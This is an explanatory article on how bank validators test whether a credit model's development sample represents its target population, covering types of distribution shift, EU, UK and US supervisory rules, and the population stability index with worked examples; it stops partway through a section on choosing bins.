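# Testing whether a bank model's development data represent its target population, and why the test fails for general-purpose AI models

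## What a development sample is and why validators compare it with a population

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, how much money to hold against losses and which card payments to block. Analysts build each model from a development sample, which consists of past cases whose outcomes the bank already knows. The bank then applies the model to a target population, which consists of the cases whose outcomes it wants to predict. A representativeness check compares the two groups because a model that fits its development sample closely can still make poor predictions for a population with a different make-up.

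The check assumes that someone can identify the target population. This is usually possible for a credit model, whose population might be next year's loan applicants or the loans now on the bank's books. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, because its developer offers it for many uses without fixing them in advance. The methods developed around credit, which is also where they are easiest to understand.

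### A lender and its scorecard

A lender that granted 10,000 personal loans some years ago might want a quick, consistent way to assess new applicants. Its analysts could use the borrowers' application forms and the outcomes of their loans to fit a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each answer on the form, such as a steady salary or the number of years at the same address. An applicant's score is the sum of these points.

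The outcome of interest is default, a failure to repay as agreed. Consumer lenders commonly count a borrower as defaulting at three months in arrears, though Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, points out that people chose this threshold and that four months might be more useful if economic conditions changed. The lender converts each score into a probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower will default within a set period. A separate model may estimate loss given default (LGD), the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover after a default. The expected loss is the PD multiplied by the LGD and the amount owed, so a £5,000 loan with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 40% has an expected loss of £40.

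A PD model can be good or bad at two things that are easily confused, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, in this technical sense, is how well the model ranks risks, so that borrowers who go on to default have worse scores than borrowers who repay. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match actual default rates. Among 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 2%, for example, about 20 should default. Doubling every PD would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. A lender that simply accepts the best-scoring half of its applicants can tolerate that error, but one that sets interest rates or reserves from the PDs can't.

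Before the scorecard goes into use, people who did not build it examine it, which bankers call independent validation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies revised in April 2026, calls for reviewers with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the model changed. It places the choice of data within the conceptual soundness review, the part of validation that examines a model's design and assumptions. The comparison between sample and population belongs in that review.

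### Three ways the sample and the population can differ

Write x for what the lender knows about a case when it decides, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for default and y = 0 for repayment. P_dev(x, y) is then the share of the development sample with each combination of x and y, and P_target(x, y) is the corresponding share of the target population. Either one splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

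P(x) is the mix of inputs. P(y | x) is the default risk for a given input, and it is the part a PD model estimates. The overall default rate is the share of each kind of borrower multiplied by that kind's risk, summed over all kinds.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose x records only whether a borrower is salaried or self-employed. The table compares the invented lender's development sample with three target populations of 10,000 people each.

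| | Development sample | Different mix | Default rate doubled | Different risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 8,000 | 5,000 | 7,867 | 8,000 |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,133 | 2,000 |
| Default rate, salaried | 2% | 2% | 4.1% | 4% |
| Default rate, self-employed | 10% | 10% | 18.8% | 2% |
| Overall default rate | 3.6% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

The "different mix" column shows covariate shift, in which P(x) has changed but P(y | x) has not. Perhaps the lender began advertising to tradespeople; Hand names marketing and advertising among the main reasons why applicant populations change. The scorecard's PDs of 2% and 10% are still right for every individual, but any figure that depends on the mix is now wrong. A manager who budgets for the old default rate of 3.6% will expect 360 defaults and get 600.

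According to Hand, covariate shift does not harm the scorecard itself if x contains everything that predicts the outcome and the model's mathematical form can express the true relationship. He thought it would take a brave person to vouch for both conditions. Suppose half the self-employed group are established traders, who default at 5%, and half are new starters, who default at 15%, but the application form does not record which they are. Their average is the 10% in the table. If the advertising brings in four new starters for every established trader, the average rises to 13%. The scorecard still predicts 10%, so it is now wrong about the self-employed, even though no individual trader has become riskier.

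In the "default rate doubled" column, a recession has doubled the number of defaults while the make-up of defaulters, and of repayers, stays as it was: 44% of defaulters and 81% of repayers are salaried, just as in the development sample. Statisticians call this prior shift. By Bayes' rule it multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor,

[0.072 / 0.928] ÷ [0.036 / 0.964] ≈ 2.08,

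so the ranking survives and the calibration does not. The repair is cheap: add one constant to everyone's log-odds.

The last column is concept shift, in which the same input carries a different risk in the two populations. Strictly, prior shift is a special case of concept shift in which the risk changes in a regular way. Suppose a large local employer lays off staff while the building trades boom. The mix of applicants and the overall default rate might still match the development sample exactly, but the scorecard would now rank the employer's staff and building workers in the wrong order. Concept shift can also occur without any change in behaviour, if the bank redefines default between building the model and using it.

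On the day the scorecard goes live, the bank has the new applicants' forms but not their outcomes. The validator can therefore compare P_dev(x) with P_target(x) immediately, but can compare the two versions of P(y | x) only after the outcomes of enough loans are known.

### Why good test results do not settle the matter

Developers usually test a scorecard by setting aside a random portion of the development sample, say 30%, fitting the scorecard on the rest, and measuring its errors on the held-out part. This guards against overfitting, where a model reproduces accidents of the particular records it was fitted to. But both portions come from the same distribution, P_dev(x, y), so the held-out error estimates the average error under that distribution only. In the invented lender's case, held-out borrowers would default at about 2% and 10%, and the scorecard would look almost perfectly calibrated,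 whichever column of the table future borrowers resembled.

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace part of the confusion to the word "generalization". Machine-learning researchers use it for performance on held-out data, but it seems to imply that the model will also perform well where people use it. A model can avoid overfitting and still learn a pattern that does not hold there.

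Hand studied 92,258 customers who took out 24-month unsecured personal loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The records included 17 predictor variables for each customer, and 8.86% of the customers turned out to be bad risks. Hand built a classification rule on data from just before this period, then tracked its misclassification rate without updating the rule. The rate rose. Because the rule's coefficients were fixed, the population must have changed, but the error rate alone is not enough to tell whether the mix of customers changed or the risks did.

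In a second exercise, Hand fitted two models, a simple linear one and a more elaborate decision tree, to alternate customers from the first 5,000. He then applied both to the customers in between and to later ones up to the 60,000th. The tree had the lower cost-weighted error at first, but its advantage began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so a bank that waited for complete outcomes on its first 5,000 customers would put the model into service at about the 40,000th. By then the tree would have been losing the advantage it had shown on test data from the same period as its development data.

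Out-of-time testing is a partial answer. The developer fits the scorecard on loans from, say, 2019 to 2021 and tests it on loans from 2022, so the test records come from a later distribution. If the scorecard still ranks loans accurately but its PDs are uniformly too low, the likely cause is something like prior shift, and recalibration may be enough. If the ranking has become less accurate, the relationship between inputs and risk has probably changed.

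The test has limits. Even its most recent records must be old enough to have outcomes, and they cover only people to whom the bank chose to lend, not rejected applicants. The test also cannot expose a weakness to conditions that never arose in the period. If three years of low interest rates are compared with a fourth, for example, the test cannot show how the model would perform after a sharp rise. Any prediction has to assume that the future will resemble the past in some way, and Chasalow and Levy describe a case in which the people affected disputed that assumption. In the 1880s American life insurers charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Campaigners replied that because of the Civil War the old figures could not predict future mortality, and that Black customers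 had a right to equal treatment in any case. The two sides disagreed mainly about which population the figures described, not about their accuracy.

*Comment*, a reply to Hand's paper from the side of credit scoring, argues that much of the value practitioners add lies in anticipating shifts in the data and designing models that are relatively insensitive to them. That seems right, but the modeller must still judge how the coming population will differ from the sample, and a validator will want to know the basis for that judgement.

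### What "representative" means

Validators say they are checking whether the development sample is representative, but people have long used that word in different senses. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on it in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, find six uses in the first two papers. Calling a sample representative can be a way of praising the data without giving a reason. It can also mean that no selective forces shaped the sample, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that it is a typical or ideal case, or that it covers the population's variety. Finally, the word can stand in for a sampling method that the writer specifies later.

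Most people take a representative sample to be a miniature of the population. This idea goes back at least to 1895, when Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, presented a survey that reproduced the country in miniature. According to *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009), Kiaer picked 13 of Norway's 61 cities and 109 of its 498 municipalities, sorting the rural ones by main industry so that farming, forestry, fishing and other industries each had their proper weight. A miniature is convenient because the sample average can be used directly as the estimate for the population. But Kiaer could not calculate how far off his estimates might be. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman used Italian census data to show that such hand-picked samples could give poor results, and random sampling, which allows these calculations, prevailed.

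Another argument for random selection came from Margaret Hogg, an early advocate whom Chasalow and Levy quote. She held that only a random sample entitles one to draw conclusions about characteristics one cannot check from those one has checked. Advertising, branch locations and earlier lending rules influenced who became one of the lender's 10,000 borrowers, so the sample is neither random nor free of selective forces. Even a close match on age and income therefore does not justify conclusions about traits not recorded on the form.

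A sample also can't match its population in every respect. A scorecard with ten inputs, each in five bands, distinguishes 9,765,625 possible kinds of applicant, and no sample of 10,000 can include them all in proportion. Validators therefore have to choose which characteristics should match. Their choice depends on the population as well as the data. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) describes representativeness as a property of a sample and a population together, and notes that a sample can be representative on one parameter but not another.

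Coverage means that every relevant kind of case appears in the sample, in whatever proportion. This can conflict with making the sample a faithful miniature of the population. If farmers make up 0.5% of applicants, a faithful miniature of 10,000 contains 50 of them. If their true default rate is 10%, an estimate from those 50 has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points. Including 1,000 farmers would reduce the standard error to below one point but make the sample a worse miniature. The analyst can restore the proportions afterwards by weighting.

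Bank validation mostly uses "representative" in another sense, to mean adequate for a purpose. Supervisory rules can sound as if they require a miniature of the population, but Kruger, Schutte and Verster (2021), in *Using Model Performance to Assess the Representativeness of Data for Model Development*, ask whether two distributions are similar enough to carry results over from one to the other. They observe that two distributions are almost never identical, so a test for identity is of little help. They even count some difference as a benefit. If a bank's customers are aged 30 to 50 and an outside data set covers ages 20 to 60, the wider range enriches the model, whereas a perfect copy of the bank's own customers would only add more of the same. The paper therefore proposes adding the outside data to part of the bank's own, refitting the model, and checking whether its predictions for the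 rest of the bank's cases get worse.

Under this meaning, comparisons of proportions and coverage are still evidence, but whether a sample passes depends on how the bank will use the model. For example, if defaults double but defaulters and repayers otherwise stay the same, the invented lender's 10,000 old loans remain a sound basis for choosing the better half of its applicants, but a poor one for setting the interest rate.

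## How supervisors define the population and the points of comparison

European bank rules set one test for the data used to rank borrowers and another for the data used to estimate how many will default.

The rules apply to banks with permission to use the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) approach, under which a bank uses its own estimates of PD and LGD to calculate how much capital it must hold. Lower estimates mean less capital, so supervisors have reason to check what the estimates are based on. In 2013 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common standards for bank supervisors, reported large differences between banks' figures that came from different definitions and modelling choices rather than from differences in risk.

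### Two articles and one definition

The legal duty comes from two articles of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013. Article 174(c) requires the data used to build a model to be representative of the bank's actual borrowers or exposures (loans or other claims on which the bank could lose money). Article 179(1)(d) covers the data from which a bank estimates the size of its risks. It requires the exposures in the data, and the lending standards in force at the time, to be comparable with the bank's own, and the economic conditions behind the data to be relevant to current and foreseeable ones. Neither article specifies how to make the comparison.

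The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) set out much of the procedure. They have applied since January 2021, including to the euro area's largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly. Banks must make every effort to comply with them.

The guidelines call the target population the application portfolio. It is the actual portfolio of exposures within the scope of the PD or LGD model when the bank estimates the risk parameter, so it includes only existing contracts. Suppose the invented lender re-estimates its PDs on 30 June, when it has 12,000 personal loans on its books. Those loans are the application portfolio. People who will apply in July are not part of it, even though the lender will also use the scorecard to assess them.

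This makes sense for capital, which protects a bank against losses on loans it has already made. But for lending decisions, the target population is future applicants, whom existing loans at best approximate. A development sample could therefore satisfy Article 174(c) and still be a poor guide to which applicants the lender should accept.

A snapshot also goes out of date, so the EBA includes representativeness in the review that banks must carry out at least once a year, alongside the model's performance, stability and predictive power. Either the bank's credit risk control unit, which is responsible for the models, or its validators may do this work. The bank must write down in advance which statistical tests and metrics it will use for ranking and, separately, for estimation, and what it will do instead when a test is impossible.

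### What the bank has to compare

Paragraph 21 lists four points of comparison for model development, by which the EBA means the work that leads to a good ranking of risks. The overall aim is to ensure that poor representativeness does not significantly harm the model's performance on the application portfolio, particularly its ability to rank risks. This is close to the meaning of "representative" that Kruger and colleagues defend, which is adequacy for a purpose.

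The first point of comparison is the model's scope of application, meaning the type of exposure it covers, which may have changed since the bank collected its data. If the invented lender bought another company's car loans and began scoring them with the same scorecard, its old sample of personal loans would no longer match what the model covers. The bank would have to compare the characteristics that drive risk, such as income or loan size, before and after the purchase, and then compare both with the current portfolio. A bank can widen the scope only so far, because borrowers under one rating system should share common drivers of risk, and the bank should be able to obtain fundamentally comparable information about them. The EBA says, for example, that businesses and private individuals should not share a system because the information available about them is so different.

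The definition of default must also be consistent over time. Suppose the lender now records a default at three months in arrears but used to wait until six, and a quarter of the borrowers who reach three months catch up before the sixth. A default rate of 3.6% under the current definition would then appear as 2.7% in the older records. An analyst who combined the two periods would see a rise in risk that never happened, and would train the scorecard to treat some defaulters as good payers. Banks must adjust for such changes, examine each data source separately, and account for differences between countries if the model covers several.

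The EBA allows the development sample to use a different definition of default from the regulation's, if this does not harm the model's structure, ranking or predictive power. Under the regulation, a borrower is in default mainly when they are 90 days in arrears or the bank judges that they are unlikely to pay. An analyst with few defaults to learn from might instead count borrowers as in default at 60 days.

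When most people speak of a representativeness check, they mean the comparison of risk characteristics. The bank compares the distribution and range of the key characteristics. Paragraph 25 requires the range in the development sample to adequately reflect the values in the application portfolio, but not the reverse. If the lender's old loans ran from £1,000 to £10,000 and it now lends up to £25,000, the sample contains no evidence about loans above £10,000. If the lender had instead stopped making its largest loans, the old records of them would do less harm. The range requirement is therefore mainly about coverage, in the sense used earlier, while the comparison of distributions is closer to the idea of a miniature.

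The EBA asks banks to take loan age and economic conditions into account when they interpret the result. The risk of default changes as a loan ages, which bankers call seasoning, and a fast-growing lender has many young loans. Some characteristics also move with the economy, so a difference in borrowers' unused credit, for example, may reflect the year of the snapshot rather than a new kind of customer. If material differences remain, a bank can choose another sample, use a subset of the records or add the characteristic that differs to the model. Adding loan size to the scorecard would help if the sample had few large loans, but not if it had none.

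Lending standards and recovery policies, the last item on the list, are harder to see in the data. Suppose the lender used to telephone every applicant's employer and then stopped. New applicants might be riskier than earlier ones who gave the same answers on the form, because the calls had weeded out people who overstated their pay. Comparing the forms would not reveal this. The validator would have to learn about the change from policy documents or staff, then compare records from before and after it.

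Recovery policies affect LGD. A lender that once agreed repayment plans with defaulters but now goes straight to court may recover a different share of each debt. A new insolvency law could have the same effect even if the bank changes nothing, so the EBA includes changes in the legal environment in this part of the analysis.

### Why the share of defaulters need not match

Paragraph 27 makes an exception for the proportion of defaulters, which does not have to be the same in the development sample as in the application portfolio. The bank needs enough of both defaulters and repayers in the sample, and it must document the difference in proportions.

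The reason is that defaults are rare. The invented lender's 10,000 loans include 360 defaults and 9,640 repayments. Its analysts might keep all the defaulters and a random tenth of the repayers, which leaves 1,324 records, 27% of them defaults. They lose little information about what distinguishes the two groups, because the small number of defaulters already limited how much they could learn.

| | All 10,000 loans | Reduced sample |
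|---|---|---|
| Salaried: defaulters / repayers | 160 / 7,840 | 160 / 784 |
| Self-employed: defaulters / repayers | 200 / 1,800 | 200 / 180 |
| Odds of default, salaried | 0.0204 | 0.204 |
| Odds of default, self-employed | 0.111 | 1.11 |
| Ratio of the odds | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Discarding nine in ten repayers multiplies every borrower's odds of default by ten. Self-employed borrowers still have 5.4 times the odds of salaried ones, so their ranking doesn't change. This is prior shift again, but the analysts caused it deliberately and know its exact size. To recover the true PD for a salaried borrower, they divide the odds of 0.204 by ten, which gives odds of 0.0204, or a PD of 2%.

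This method works only if the analysts choose the repayers at random within the sample. Suppose they first drop incomplete application forms, and self-employed people leave more boxes blank. If the reduced sample has 90 self-employed repayers instead of 180, self-employed applicants' odds of default rise to 2.2 and the ratio doubles to 10.9. The scorecard would then exaggerate the risk of lending to the self-employed, and dividing by ten would not correct this. A validator who reads that the default shares differ should ask how the developers chose the repayers.

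### Stricter conditions for calibration

The EBA uses "calibration" to mean the step that sets the level of the estimates. For PD, the target is the long-run average default rate. The bank may use different data for this step, and the EBA asks for a separate assessment of them, which adds current and foreseeable economic or market conditions as a point of comparison.

A lender whose default rate was 3% in eight years out of ten and 7% in the other two has a ten-year average of 3.8%. If it calibrated on the good years alone, it would set the average PD at 3%. On 12,000 loans of £5,000 with an LGD of 40%, it would expect to lose £720,000 a year, when the long-run figure is £912,000. The same good years might be adequate for learning which borrowers are riskier than others. Even a longer record may not be enough for calibration, because the average has to reflect the likely range of default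 rates, and ten years without a recession would leave out the years when defaults are highest.

Leaving economic conditions off the development list makes sense if a recession raises every borrower's odds of default by about the same factor, as in the earlier table's example of a doubled default rate, but less sense if it hits some groups much harder and changes the ranking of borrowers by risk. The EBA guards against this only indirectly, by asking developers to consider how sensitive the risk characteristics are to the economy.

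| Point of comparison | For developing the ranking | For calibrating the level |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of application | Compare risk drivers before and after any change in coverage | Same analysis |
| Definition of default | May differ from the regulation's if the ranking does not suffer | Must follow the regulation's definition |
| Risk characteristics | Sample must reflect the range found in the application portfolio | Ranges must be comparable enough to avoid bias |
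| Lending standards and recovery policies | Past standards should be comparable with current ones | Analyse the bias that any change may cause |
| Economic conditions | Not a separate point | Must be relevant to current and foreseeable conditions |
| Usual response to a shortfall | Choose a more suitable sample | Keep the data, correct the estimate and add a margin of conservatism |

The two tasks differ most in the last row. A developer can drop old loans because they no longer resemble the portfolio, perhaps by using a shorter period, but the bank must include those loans when it calculates its long-run average. The EBA says it wanted to let banks choose how they rank risks while making the level of capital objective and comparable.

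Its example concerns defaulted loans that a bank sells to an outside investor. The bank may leave these loans out when it studies what drives recoveries, but must include them when it calculates average LGD. If 80 of 100 equal-sized defaulted loans lost 40% of their value and the other 20, sold cheaply, lost 70%, the average loss was 46%. Without this rule, a bank could call the sold loans unrepresentative, leave them out and report 40%.

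### The UK keeps the same test

In the UK, the duty in Article 174 is now in the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA's *Data representativeness* (2024) closely follows the EBA's wording. It requires the data used to build a model to represent the firm's actual exposures. It also uses the term "application portfolio", and its main test of a data set is whether the model still ranks risks well on that portfolio. For model development, the points of comparison include scope, the definition of default and the distribution of risk characteristics.

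The PRA also expects a bank that builds models from other firms' records to consider whether the data suit its own experience and to make any necessary adjustments. Under the EBA's more specific requirements, a bank must generally hold outside data to the same standards as its own, and must obtain enough information from the provider to judge how well the data represent its own portfolio and processes. A lender that bought 50,000 anonymous loan records without learning how the original lenders had chosen their borrowers could not meet the second requirement, even if the borrowers' ages and incomes closely matched those of its own customers.

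### What changed in the United States

US supervisors have relied on guidance that covers all kinds of models, not only those used for capital. Under the 2011 version, SR 11-7, a bank whose data did not represent its portfolio was to track and analyse the problem so that the model's users would know its limitations. The guidance stressed this for data from outside parties, and advised banks that bought a vendor's model to find out how far the vendor's development data represented their own situation.

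The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced that text on 17 April 2026. The new guidance does not use the word "representative". Developers' tests may include a critical assessment of "data quality, relevance, and inputs", and validators examine "data selection". Later monitoring covers changes in clients, exposures and the relevance of the data. The guidance describes understanding a vendor model's development data as sound practice, but it no longer names the bank's own situation as the point of comparison.

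Relevance is a looser test than representativeness. Personal loans made by a lender in another region are relevant to the invented lender's scorecard because they are the same product and the borrowers fill in similar forms, but those borrowers may have a very different mix of occupations. A US validator who objects to that mix must base the objection on the model's purpose, which the guidance says should guide the choice of data. A European validator can instead cite a legal duty and a list of points to compare.

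The US agencies removed the explicit instruction to compare the data with the bank's portfolio and record where they differ. This doesn't show that they now consider representativeness unimportant, because they rewrote the whole document around general principles, and a serious assessment of relevance would include much of the same work. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models.

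The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that used an unrepresentative sample could therefore still face action if the sample led to such a violation or practice, but not merely for departing from the guidance. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

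The third footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies call these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a machine-learning model that calculates PDs if it is neither generative nor agentic, but it doesn't cover a large language model that summarises applicants' finances from their letters for a loan officer. The Federal Reserve adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for such tools, so the bank decides what, if anything, to compare the tools' data with.

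In April the OCC announced that the agencies would seek views on this gap by issuing a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which reported that examiners had meanwhile begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA), still described the request as planned on 9 July. A separate request from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third agency behind SR 26-2, concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program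 as AI threats grow*.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC alone issued a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introducing a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that "super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary present-day systems. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

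*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a bank's data governance "may address" representativeness, along with data quality, origin, access and retention. These data include both what the bank feeds into the system and what the system creates through prompts, outputs and logs. Like SR 26-2, the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Its first component concerns the system's purpose rather than a portfolio. Before deployment, a bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for and who may use it.

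### A portfolio that can be listed

The European and UK rules assume that the bank can list its population. On 30 June the invented lender can query its loan database and get 12,000 rows, one for each contract, with columns for income, occupation, loan size and arrears. Every point of comparison depends on that list. Scope determines which contracts belong on it, and the risk characteristics are its columns. The definition of default sets how the bank will record each contract's outcome, and the lending standards determine how contracts came to be on the list.

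The older US guidance also assumed that a bank had a portfolio against which to judge its data. SR 26-2 is less demanding, but its monitoring provisions still refer to a bank's clients and exposures, which the bank can identify. A bank can also identify a population for a fraud model, by listing past card payments and assuming that future ones will be similar.

These rules can handle a model that serves many users. When several banks pool their loan records to build one model, the EBA has each bank make the comparison for the part of the model's scope that it uses, so nobody has to describe the population of all possible users. This works because the pooled records and each bank's portfolio both consist of loans with known terms and recorded outcomes, which the bank can compare directly.

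## How validators measure differences between two distributions

After listing the target population, a validator measures how much it differs from the development sample. Banks usually start with the population stability index (PSI), which reduces the differences between two sets of percentages to one number.

### Calculating the population stability index

The validator divides the development sample into bins, usually bands of the model's score, and finds the share of cases in each. The same bands then give a second set of shares for the target population. Write e for a band's "expected" share, the one in the development sample, and a for its "actual" share in the target population. The index is

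PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. Suppose the invented lender splits its development sample into five equal bands and finds that its current borrowers have better scores.

| Score band | Development share (e) | Target share (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
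| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 (safest) | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

No band's contribution can be negative, because a − e and ln(a / e) always have the same sign, so a rise in one band never cancels a fall in another. The logarithm gives more weight to proportionally larger changes. Bands 1 and 5 both change by ten percentage points, but band 1 contributes more because its share halved, while band 5's grew by only half.

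*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) shows that the PSI formula is identical to the Jeffreys divergence, a measure from information theory. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, each of which measures how much evidence, on average, a case from one distribution gives that it came from that distribution rather than the other. Because the PSI adds the two, swapping the sample and the population doesn't change it.

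The PSI also does not indicate whether the target population is riskier or safer than the development sample. Suppose the PDs in the five bands are 10%, 5%, 3%, 2% and 1%, which gives an average PD of 4.2% in the development sample. With the target shares in the table, the average falls to 3.15%. If those shares were reversed, with 30% in the riskiest band and 10% in the safest, the average would rise to 5.25%, but the PSI would still be 0.135.

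Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, points out that the usual PSI does not depend on the order of the bins either. If a tenth of all borrowers moved from band 1 to band 2, the average PD would fall by half a point, compared with 0.9 points if they moved to band 5 instead. The PSI would be 0.110 in both cases.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Validators customarily treat a PSI below 0.10 as little change, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a sign that the bank may have to rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and these cut-offs to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book, *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis gave the cut-offs in an example and did not connect them to sample size or to any stated amount of change in the population.

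Other authors use different boundaries. Sudjianto and Burakov set them at 0.02 and 0.10, and say recalibration is needed above 0.10. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets them at 0.1 and 0.2. The lender's 0.135 is therefore a reason to investigate under Lewis's rule, a reason to recalibrate under Sudjianto and Burakov's, and a "minor change" under *Metric Hub*'s.

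The European Central Bank (ECB) collects the population stability index (PSI) from banks but sets no pass mark for it. In its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), the ECB asks for a PSI that compares a bank's loss given default (LGD) estimates at the beginning and end of a one-year period. This shows whether the portfolio changed during the year, but not whether it resembles the development sample, because a portfolio that already differed from the sample could remain stable all year.

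### How sample size changes the meaning of a PSI

Two random samples from the same population will almost never have identical shares in every band, so some PSI above zero is due to chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that banks used the customary cut-offs without knowing how often they would raise a false alarm or miss a real change. In 2020 Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo published a formula for the part due to chance, which Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, restate and extend to related measures. If the two populations do not differ,

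PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

where n and m are the sizes of the two samples, B is the number of bins, and χ²(B − 1) is a random number from the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of B − 1 squared, independent standard normal variables. There are B − 1 of them because the shares must add up to 100%, so the last share is fixed once the others are known.

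The formula follows from approximating ln(a / e) as (a − e) / e when a and e are close, which makes the PSI roughly the sum of (a − e)² / e. This sum has the form of Karl Pearson's chi-square statistic, apart from a factor for sample size. As the two samples grow, the squared gaps between their shares shrink in proportion to the factor 1/n + 1/m.

Five bins give four degrees of freedom, and a chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom is below 9.49 in 95% of cases. The 95% limit for the PSI is therefore 9.49 × (1/n + 1/m).

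| Cases in each sample | Average PSI with no true difference | 95% limit | Chance of exceeding 0.10 with no true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.019 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0019 | Practically zero |

If the lender's 0.135 came from two samples of 1,000, the probability of a value that high by chance would be less than one in a trillion. With two samples of 100, the probability would be about 15%, so the value would not be real evidence of a difference. The limit depends mostly on the size of the smaller sample. For a development sample of 10,000 and a target sample of 100, the limit is 0.096, which is half the limit for two samples of 100 but about 50 times the limit for two samples of 10,000.

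Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often a PSI reaches 0.25, the customary trigger for rebuilding a model. With ten equal bins, a fixed reference distribution and only 50 current borrowers, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of simulations even though the population had not changed. They then changed the population enough to produce a true PSI of 0.10. With 500 borrowers, the PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of simulations, which they present as a failure to detect change. That criticism is weaker than the one about false alarms, because a large sample should produce a PSI close to the true value, and 0.10 is well below the trigger.

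The rules conflict in some of their real examples, which come from a large South African financial company. One portfolio had 50 borrowers in five grades, with 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14 borrowers where the reference distribution had ten in each. Its PSI was 0.310, high enough for a rebuild under Lewis's rule but just within the limit from Yurdakul and Naranjo's formula at a 10% rate of false alarms. That limit was calculated for a reference sample that also had 50 borrowers. With a reference sample of 10,000, the limit would be half as high, and the same portfolio would fail even at a 1% rate of false alarms. A validator who uses the formula therefore needs the true size of both samples.

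Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples, with ten bins, and found a close match. Their average PSI of 0.018 matches the formula for samples of 1,000, but they state a sample size of 500, for which the formula gives 0.036. In other simulations, with 200 cases in each sample, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time did so up to 6.1% of the time. They recommend at least 400 cases in the smaller sample.

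The formula also assumes that the two samples are independent, but Potgieter and colleagues note that in banking they often are not, for instance because the same customers appear in both. This overlap makes the samples more alike than independent ones would be, so the formula's limit is too high and the test misses some real changes.

Sudjianto and Burakov propose a different test, which divides the PSI by a standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. The test fails when there is no true difference, because the ratio then behaves like the square root of a chi-square variable. With five bins, the ratio would then exceed the usual 5% threshold of 1.645 about 61% of the time. For the lender's PSI of 0.135 from two samples of 100, the ratio is 2.5, which a validator using this test would wrongly treat as strong evidence of a change.

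### Choosing bins and dealing with empty ones

A validator can change the PSI by redrawing the bins. If the lender merged band 1 with band 2 and band 4 with band 5, its PSI would fall from 0.135 to 0.118. Merging can never raise the index, because it hides any movement between the merged bands. Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because they contain so few cases that the index mostly reflects chance differences.

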